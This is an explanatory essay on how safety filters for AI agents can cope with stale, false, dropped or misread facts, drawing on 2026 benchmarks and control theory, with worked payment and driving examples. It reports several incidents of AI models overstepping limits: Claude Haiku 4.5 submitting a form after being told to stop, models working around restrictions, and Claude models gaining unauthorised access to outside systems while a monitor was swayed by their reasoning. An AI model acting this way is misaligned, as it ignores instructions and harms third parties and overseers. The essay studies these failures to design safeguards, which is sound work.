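An incident in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) has a similar cause. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form on a real website, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic attributes most of the other cases in the report to persistence, meaning that the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

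An agent doesn't need an error bound on a missing fact if it can look the fact up with a tool. Otherwise, the nearest equivalent to a bound is the range of values the fact could take. For example, a card with a daily limit of $300 can have at most $300 in pending payments from any one day, but most facts have no such limit.

### Facts that have changed since the agent read them

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 227 tasks in which the world changes partway through. For example, an agent looking for the cheapest flight may find that prices have shifted since it compared them. For each task, the researchers had another agent carry out the plan that would have worked without the change, and confirmed that the plan now failed. The agent being tested therefore has to notice the change and find a new plan or, in some tasks, report that the goal has become impossible.

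When the benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 35% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 13%. Hui and colleagues found three recurring faults in the failed runs: agents kept acting on the old state, misdiagnosed what had changed, or didn't check whether their new plan had worked. The overall score doesn't separate these faults from ordinary planning errors, so the best model's 65% failure rate doesn't mean it missed 65% of changes. Newer models would probably do better, and training on similar tasks seems to help a great deal. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 27% after such training, while an 8-billion-parameter model without it scored 5%.

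Agents may miss changes partly because they stop looking. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) reports signs of this in a toy grid game in which the agent must collect keys and reach a door. The agent receives a noisy view of the cells around it and can use energy to look further. Every 25 steps, hidden "weather" can change how reliably the agent moves and how fast it uses energy. The stronger models did nearly all their extra looking in the first few steps, although the game kept changing. Because looking uses energy, some of this restraint may have been sensible. The best success rate was 50% on the smallest grid and 38% on the largest.

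For a robot, the possible error in an old reading grows gradually, because physical objects can move only so fast. A folder's access setting can change completely in an instant, so an old reading has no useful error limit, only a probability of being out of date. Suppose someone changes the setting on 1% of days. A reading from an hour ago is then out of date with a probability of about 0.04%. For a reading from 30 days ago, the probability is up to

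1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

A company could estimate such rates from its own logs, but none of these benchmarks does. A hard limit requires preventing the change, for example by locking the folder's settings until the agent finishes.

### False reports

A tool may confirm that it has saved something when it hasn't. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured how much this harms an agent. They used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, and stopped an agent just after its first successful change to the data. They then restored the database either with or without that change, and independently set the tool's reply, or receipt, to report success or failure. A language model took over and tried to finish the task. These are the average success rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5:

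| Receipt | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |

In both columns, the true receipt led to better results. A false report of success lowered results by 17 percentage points, and a false report of failure lowered them by 11. The sizes of these effects may not be strictly comparable, because only the failure receipt includes an explicit statement of whether any data changed. The researchers repeated the test with six more models. At their stricter statistical standard, the effect of a success receipt depended on the true state of the database for six of the eight models.

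Pakhomov and colleagues had to create the false receipts themselves, because all 72 successful changes in the original runs were in the database. With no false receipts in 72 changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. For tools that fail by accident, a measured rate like this is the closest equivalent to a sensor's error bound, but it is only a probability. At 4% per change, a task with ten changes would include at least one false receipt about a third of the time. The figure also comes from simulated apps, so a real service would need its own measurements.

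Attackers are harder to allow for. The aircraft filter of Rober, Rose and How can bound the effect of tampering because it assumes an attacker changes each pixel only slightly. Text has no equivalent of a slight change, since replacing the single word "restricted" with "public" reverses the meaning. A designer can still work out which text an attacker could have written. Anyone can put false claims in an email or on a web page, but the bank's own database is much harder to alter. This identifies which reports may be false, but it doesn't limit how false they can be.

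The agent's instructions can also be false. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

### Facts dropped or misread

The tool outputs in those incidents contained considerable evidence that the internet was real, so the models had the information they needed, but two of them explained it away. When Anthropic showed individual tool outputs to fresh copies of one of these two, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. A longer context can evidently make a model worse at interpreting the latest observation.

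Models also misread evidence in more ordinary conversations. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers hid the two remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of conversation and asked models three questions about each scenario. One is simply whether the old fact still holds. Another wrongly assumes that it does, as in a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The last is a request, such as one for a commuting plan, that mentions neither remark but can't be answered well without the later one.

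The best of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. The models often retrieved the later remark but still gave advice that ignored it. Some of the scenarios are debatable, however. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat, and the intended conclusion is that they no longer live there. The user could be on holiday, so a careful agent would treat the move as likely rather than certain.

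Software that shortens or repairs an agent's history can introduce new errors. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this with AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills the empty squares of a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. They stopped 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, then changed the history but left the wrong value in the grid. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued each run for up to 24 steps. They measured how many of the next three squares that needed attention ended up correct. These three usually included the square with the wrong value.

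A note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value originally lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Both edits put the correct value in the context, but the rewritten history hid the fact that the grid still needed correcting. This is the obvious explanation for the different results, although the edits also differed in other ways, and most runs used up all 24 steps.

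Facts dropped from the context needn't cause errors if the full log still exists, because software can search the log. For misread facts, the only possible bound is an error rate measured on test questions, but a 45% error rate on deliberately difficult questions about users' lives is weak evidence of how often an agent will misread a bank statement.

### Whether a model acts on what it knows

Anthropic first said that the security incidents happened because the models believed they were in a simulation, as their written reasoning repeatedly stated. It later concluded that the models' own statements did not justify such strong claims about their beliefs. One model kept taking harmful actions after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. What an agent says about the world is therefore weak evidence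 of what the model has worked out.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to read a model's beliefs from its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 maze. Simple classifiers, called probes, learned to infer from the activations where the model was, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The model received the whole maze as text at every step, so it couldn't fail for lack of information.

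On states that the probes hadn't trained on, they were right about the key and the door every time before the model began to reason. They put the model within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. To compare these beliefs with the model's behaviour, the researchers also estimated from its choices how much it valued each state. They then calculated

gap = value of the best action under the belief − value of the chosen action

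where both values are averages over the states that the belief considers possible. A gap of zero means that the action fits the belief.

Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to act immediately and 0.27 when it could reason first. Reasoning didn't make the beliefs more precise. Once the model had reasoned, the probes placed it within one cell of its true position only 60.8% of the time. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then tried to walk into it.

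A monitor that reads activations might catch mistakes of this kind, because the activations contain the information even when the model doesn't act on it. But the evidence is thin. The maze is a toy problem, and the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's preferences. A probe also can't recover a pending payment that never appeared in the context.

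### Giving the agent an explicit belief

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a separate program, not the language model, to track the state. The program keeps a probability for every possible state and updates it in two steps, prediction and correction, as a Kalman filter does. The language model receives only these probabilities and chooses an action.

Suppose the program puts the chance of a pending payment at 10%. If there is a 5% chance that a new payment appears overnight, the prediction step raises this to

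0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

Suppose also that the bank sends an alert for 80% of pending payments and never sends a false one. If no alert arrives, the correction step lowers the probability to

(0.145 × 0.2) / (0.145 × 0.2 + 0.855) ≈ 3.3%

An earlier version of the algorithm left out the prediction step by mistake. Here it would give 2.2%, because it doesn't account for a possible new payment.

Chattopadhayay and Halder hide the transcript from the language model. Two transcripts can justify the same probabilities but, because their wording or order differs, lead a language model to different actions. If the probabilities are correct, they contain everything in the transcript that matters for choosing the best action, but the language model may not choose it.

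The engine improved results on two toy problems. In the Tiger problem, an agent must work out by listening which of two doors hides a tiger. The other is a small network-security task. Both came with a complete list of states and correct probabilities for every change and observation. A real bank account comes with neither, so someone would have to estimate the 5% and the 80%, and the program could never assign a probability to a state missing from its list. The language model couldn't notice the omission either, because the transcript is hidden from it.

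*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need such a model at run time because it keeps the belief in words. One language model maintains a list of short claims about the world and labels each on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". Another receives the list, the goal and the latest observation, but not the earlier history, and chooses the next action. The researchers trained the two together by reinforcement learning and rewarded the first partly for claims that matched the true state, so training still required an environment in which that state was known.

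They tested the method on text adventure games, which are also toy problems. The agents trained only on the Quest game. The table compares their success rates with those of agents that learned by reinforcement learning to choose actions directly:

| Game | 3-billion model, direct | 3-billion model, Agent-BRACE | 4-billion model, direct | 4-billion model, Agent-BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quest | 56.0% | 78.5% | 74.0% | 88.0% |
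| Treasure | 67.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 81.0% |
| Cooking | 51.5% | 58.5% | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| Average | 58.3% | 72.8% | 74.0% | 79.3% |

Explicit uncertainty helped in five of the six comparisons, but the labels may not be accurate enough for a filter to rely on. Singh and colleagues measure the labels' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (counted as 1 or 0). The score improved from 0.40 early in a game to 0.28 later. Always answering 50% would score 0.25 on the usual scale for yes-or-no claims, so even the later labels may be less accurate than that. A filter could treat "possible" as a reason to check a fact, but it shouldn't convert the word into a probability and calculate a risk from it.

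### Keeping the task state outside the model

Sometimes the state that matters is that of the task itself, such as which steps are finished, cancelled or waiting for another step. Ordinary software can track this exactly. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how best to use such a record. A simulated user gives an agent a procurement project, asks for its steps out of order and changes the plan partway through. The agent must carry out each permitted step once, and mustn't repeat a finished step just because the user mentions it again. These are the success rates for Qwen3-235B, without step-by-step reasoning, on projects with 15 steps:

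| What the agent receives | Success |
|---|---|
| Only the transcript | 38% |
| An accurate checklist at every turn | 55% |
| An instruction based on the recorded state, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instruction, with a gate that refuses actions that violate the state | 98% |

The low score with the checklist is another example of a model failing to act on information in its context. In one run, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step. With step-by-step reasoning, the differences between the methods shrank, and the last two no longer differed significantly.

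The gate marks a step as done only when it has a receipt, even if the agent claims to have finished. The gate works even if the agent doesn't track the state. A simple program with no memory, which tries to carry out every request, scored 99% behind the gate.

That figure depends on a record that is almost always right. In the main experiment, the agent carries out a step by writing a line with the correct code, and that line is also the receipt, so the record can't differ from the world in the way it did in AppWorld.

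Results on two outside benchmarks were mixed. In simulated airline customer service, a gate built from the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when to act, showing the agent the record worked at least as well as either method with instructions. The smaller model did worse when the gate's judgement was enforced than when it had only the transcript. A gate is useful when a record settles whether an action is allowed, but can do harm when it has to interpret text.

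### A filter that checks for itself

The agent and the filter can have different information about the state. Safety depends mainly on the filter's information, which doesn't have to come from the agent's context. Before allowing an action, the filter can query the system of record (the database or service that holds the authoritative data), such as the bank's ledger or the file server's permission table.

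This largely solves the problem of dropped and misread facts, because the filter can look up the balance without reading the conversation. False claims in emails, web pages or the agent's own reasoning no longer matter either, provided the filter doesn't use them. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed the most serious of the four security incidents, because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. A program that tests whether the machine can reach the internet isn't open to persuasion. (Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block actions, did catch this kind of behaviour reliably.)

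A direct query also gives more recent information, although a folder's settings can still change between the query and the agent's action. The filter can also supply facts that no tool reported to the agent, if its designer thought to include a query for them. For example, it might look up pending card payments that the bank's web page doesn't show.

The filter also affects what the agent knows, so it needs to tell the agent when it blocks a change. In the AppWorld experiment, agents whose change was missing from the database did much better when the receipt reported the failure than when it reported success. A filter that discards an action but returns the usual confirmation could prevent one harmful change and still leave the agent to do the rest of its work as if the change had been made.

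A system of record can also hold the wrong value. In AgentCE-Bench, the agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of the original runs. In 393 of those runs (37%), the grid still contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as entered. These confirmations were accurate, so a filter that queried the grid would have found the same values and would have needed the correct answers to recognise the mistake.

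The filter must also check the right record. When an agent tries to pay "the usual supplier", something has to match that phrase to an account before the filter can look up the account's status. If a language model inside the filter does the matching, it can reintroduce the risk of misreading.

Many facts, such as the user's broken leg, have no system of record. Others exist only in someone else's systems. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was about to submit the form, only the website's software determined whether another confirmation page would follow, and neither the model nor a filter could have looked that up.

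## What a filter can do when several states are possible

When a filter can't look up a missing fact, it has to work with a list of possible states, and any action it takes has to be safe in all of them. Checking that failure is still avoidable in each state isn't enough, because different states may require different actions and the filter can take only one at a time.

Suppose a car is coming to a point where the road splits into two lanes. A van has broken down in one lane, the car's sensors can't tell which, and it is too late to brake.

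| Action | Van in the left lane | Van in the right lane |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left lane | Crash | Safe |
| Take the right lane | Safe | Crash |
| Brake | Crash | Crash |

Each column contains a safe action, so the safety value V is positive in both states. But no row is safe in both columns. Checking each possible state s separately amounts to calculating

min over s of [ max over a of V(f(s, a)) ]

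This lets the controller choose a different action a for each state, which it could do only if it knew the state. The filter should instead calculate

max over a of [ min over s of V(f(s, a)) ]

which is never larger, and is negative here.

Even the second formula is too optimistic, because V is calculated as if the controller will know the true state from the next step onwards. A moment before the situation in the table, the car could still have stopped before the fork. Driving on at that point keeps V positive whichever lane the van is in, so it passes the second test too, but it leads to the situation in the table.

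### The largest family of safe sets

For a model with finitely many states, there is an exact solution, which classifies sets of states instead of single states. It looks for a family of sets in which every set B meets two conditions:

- B contains no failure state.
- There is an action a after which, whatever the controller observes, the states that are still possible again form a set in the family.

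If Post(B, a) contains every state that a can lead to from B, and γ(o) contains every state compatible with the observation o, then the states still possible after o are those in both:

Post(B, a) ∩ γ(o)

In *A Lattice Theory for Solving Games of Imperfect Information*, De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin prove that a controller can avoid failure exactly when every possible first observation leaves it with a set of possible states in the largest such family.

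An algorithm can find that family by starting with every set that contains no failure state and deleting those that have no suitable action. Each deletion can leave other sets without a suitable action, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes. In the car example, the first pass deletes the pair of states at the fork. "Drive on" is then no longer suitable for the pair a moment earlier, but that pair stays in the family because braking still works, so the filter brakes before the fork.

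If a camera can identify the van's lane by the time the car reaches the fork, driving on leads to one known state or the other. Each is safe on its own, so the filter lets the car continue. The method thus accounts for information the controller will receive later.

De Wulf and colleagues give a small example with seven states. The controller can act in only three of them, and must choose action a in states 1 and 3 and action b in state 2. The computation at first keeps states 1 and 3 as a pair, because a works in both. The next pass deletes the pair, because after a the controller might be unable to tell state 2 from one of the others. In the end, each of the three states is safe only on its own, so the controller has to remember enough of its past observations to know exactly which state it is in.

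### Where the results come from

In control theory, *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) studies a version of this problem, namely when a controller can keep a system within a permitted region despite bounded disturbances. If the controller measures the state exactly, the paper's conditions determine whether this is possible. With noisy measurements, the conditions can confirm that such a controller exists but can't rule one out.

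The construction with sets of states goes back to *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (Reif, 1984), which deals with games where each player can hide part of the position. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) extended it from safety to more complicated goals.

In a partially observable Markov decision process, chance takes the place of the opponent. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, set out what is known about safety in that case. Deciding whether a controller can avoid failure with certainty is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model in the worst case, whatever the algorithm. If certainty is impossible and one wants the highest achievable probability of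 staying safe for ever, no algorithm can calculate it for every model, or even approximate it. (For a task with a fixed number of steps, a program could in principle try every course of action.)

To make safety certain, the designer has to know which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely they are. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) use this practical advantage to build a filter in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*.

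### How many sets there are

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is about a million for 20 states and a trillion for 40. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states, and the number of sets then has 309 digits.

Most of these sets never need checking separately. If a set is safe, so is every smaller set within it, because the same actions work with fewer possibilities. A program can therefore store just the largest safe sets. But it can't assume that two safe sets combine into a larger safe one. Junges and colleagues prove that the combined set is safe if a single policy works for both, and the car at the fork has no such policy. Their program searches for simple policies and adds the sets that each one makes safe. It can handle models with billions of sets, but it may miss some safe ones, in which case the filter rejects actions it could have allowed.

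Another way to reduce the work is to divide the model. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) compute a separate filter for each part and connect the filters at the borders. A grid of 64 cells has about 18 quintillion sets of cells, but four quarters of 16 cells have only about 262,000 in total, ignoring the border cells that the quarters share. They used this method to compute filters for environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

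Some problems can't be shortened like this. Berwanger and Doyen (2008), in *On the Power of Imperfect Information*, describe a game in which a token moves round one of three loops, with 2, 3 and 5 positions. The controller doesn't know which loop the token is on. At every step it must name a loop, and it loses if it names the token's loop just as the token completes a lap. At step 6, a token on either of the first two loops would complete a lap, so the controller must name the third. At step 30, a token on any of the loops would complete a lap, so any choice could lose. The controller has to reset the game before then, so it must be able to count to 30 although there are only 10 positions. With ten loops, whose lengths are the first ten prime numbers, there are 129 positions and the controller must count to about 6.5 billion.

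### A payment that times out

Software agents can face the same problem as the car. Suppose an agent tries to pay a $300 electricity bill through a payment service, and the call times out. Either the payment failed, or it went through and the reply got lost. The agent must not pay twice or leave the bill unpaid past its due date.

| Next action | First payment went through | First payment failed |
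|---|---|---|
| Send the payment again | Paid twice | Paid once |
| Stop | Paid once | Unpaid |
| Look up the status, then pay only if the payment failed | Paid once | Paid once |
| Send it again with the same request identifier | Paid once | Paid once |

Sending the payment again and stopping are each safe in only one of the states, like the two lanes. Unlike the car, the agent probably has days to find out which state it is in. It can look up the payment's status, which changes nothing and leaves only one possible state.

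But the table omits a third state, in which the first request is still on its way. The service then reports no payment, the agent pays again, and the first request arrives a minute later. The answer "no payment found" therefore leaves two possible states, and paying again is safe only if the first request was lost. The agent first has to cancel that request or wait until it can no longer arrive.

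A request identifier, a unique code attached to the payment request, also solves this problem. If the service receives the same code twice, it makes the payment once and answers the second request with the result of the first. Engineers call such a request idempotent. The two requests can arrive in either order, but both must carry the same code, and the service has to keep that code until the second one arrives. An agent that makes up a new code for each attempt can still pay twice, so it is safer for the filter to create and store the code.

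The code also has to be on the first request, since nobody can add it after a timeout. If the service has no reliable status lookup, a payment request without a code can leave two possible states, with a safe action for each but none that is safe in both. The filter should therefore add a code before sending the request, or leave the payment to the user if the service doesn't accept codes.

### What each response assumes

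A filter that can't find an ordinary action that is safe in every possible state has a few other options:

| Response | What it assumes | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Standing still is safe in every possible state | A bill that is due today |
| Ask a person | Someone who knows more than the filter will answer in time | A user who has seen only the same timeout message |
| Look first | A safe observation can tell the states apart, and its answer will still be true when the agent acts | A status lookup while the first request is on its way |
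| Take a reversible step | Someone can undo the step before it does lasting harm | An email that the recipient has already read |

Asking a person doesn't help if they have the same information as the filter, because they can't tell the possible states apart either. The wording of the question therefore matters. A user is likely to guess when asked "Should I try again?", but can answer "Has $300 left your account?" by checking.

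An agent often has to take a detour to find out which state it is in. The robots of Vahs and colleagues sometimes have to move away from the goal to learn where they are. Junges and colleagues use a simpler example, a maze with three corridors that look identical from inside. The middle corridor leads down to the goal, and the other two lead down to traps. Going up one cell is safe in all three, and the junctions at the top look different, so the agent can then tell which way to go. Nobody has to program this detour separately, because the set-of-states method finds it if the filter must keep the goal reachable.

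Going up one cell is also reversible. Software offers many reversible steps, such as moving a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it, or saving an email as a draft. They are useful even when they reveal nothing, because they let the agent continue with the rest of its work while it still doesn't know which state it is in.

Asking and looking both take time, so they require that the agent can safely wait for the answer. This is a weaker requirement than that the agent can safely stop for good.

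### When stopping causes the harm

Baheri and Wei's certificates assume that an agent that hasn't yet failed can always halt safely, but Pandya, Bland and their four co-authors object that refusing to act can itself cause harm. Each position is right for its own examples. Files usually stay as they are when an agent stops editing them, but a car keeps moving when the agent controlling it stops acting.

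A filter that works with sets of states can treat stopping as one more action and check whether it is safe in every possible state, so it doesn't need a general rule about whether stopping is safe. The result can change with time. After a timeout, the agent can safely stop and ask the user if the electricity bill is due in ten days, but not if it is due that day, because the bill may still be unpaid. The filter therefore has to make sure that someone finds out whether the bill has been paid while stopping is still safe, just as the car has to brake before it gets too close to the fork.

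If the filter misses that moment, it may have no safe action left. The set-of-states method then can't help choose an action, because it treats all failures as equal. The designer has to decide in advance which failure is worse and estimate how likely each one is. If the van is in the left lane nine times out of ten, taking the right lane is better than taking the left. Braking may be better still if it makes the crash much less severe. For the bill, a company might prefer paying twice to missing the due date, because it can ask for a refund.

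### What caution costs

If a filter allows only actions that are safe in every possible state, adding a possible state never allows a new action and often rules one out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of switching on a light, which is useful and almost always safe but dangerous if there is a gas leak. If the filter can never rule out a leak, it must keep the light off forever, however unlikely the leak is.

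Suppose an agent's payment requests sometimes time out, and in 95 out of 100 timeouts the payment failed. A filter that blocks every retry without a request identifier prevents five double payments but also blocks 95 harmless retries. If each retry carries the original request's identifier, the payment service can recognize duplicates and the filter can allow all 100.

The designer could instead ignore very unlikely states, but as with pointwise guarantees, the risk adds up over a long task. If the ignored states have a combined probability of 0.1% at each action, the risk over 100 actions can reach 10%.

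Carr and colleagues tested a seemingly less restrictive alternative to a filter, in which agents that learn by trial and error get a list of possible states and choose their own actions. The list helped the agents learn, but they still took unsafe actions because it didn't show what each action could lead to. Only the agents with a filter stayed safe while learning. They continued to behave safely when the researchers gradually switched the filter off after training, which suggests that an overly strict filter can sometimes be temporary. But the guarantee ends when the filter is off, so removing it is reasonable only where an occasional failure is acceptable.

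Carr and colleagues also found that a filter designed only to avoid failure can block every action. They therefore require it to also keep the goal reachable, which stops the agent from entering places where it would be safe but could never finish its task. This requirement can't help with the light switch if every route to the goal requires light, but a gas detector can, because a reliable reading of "no gas" rules out a leak.
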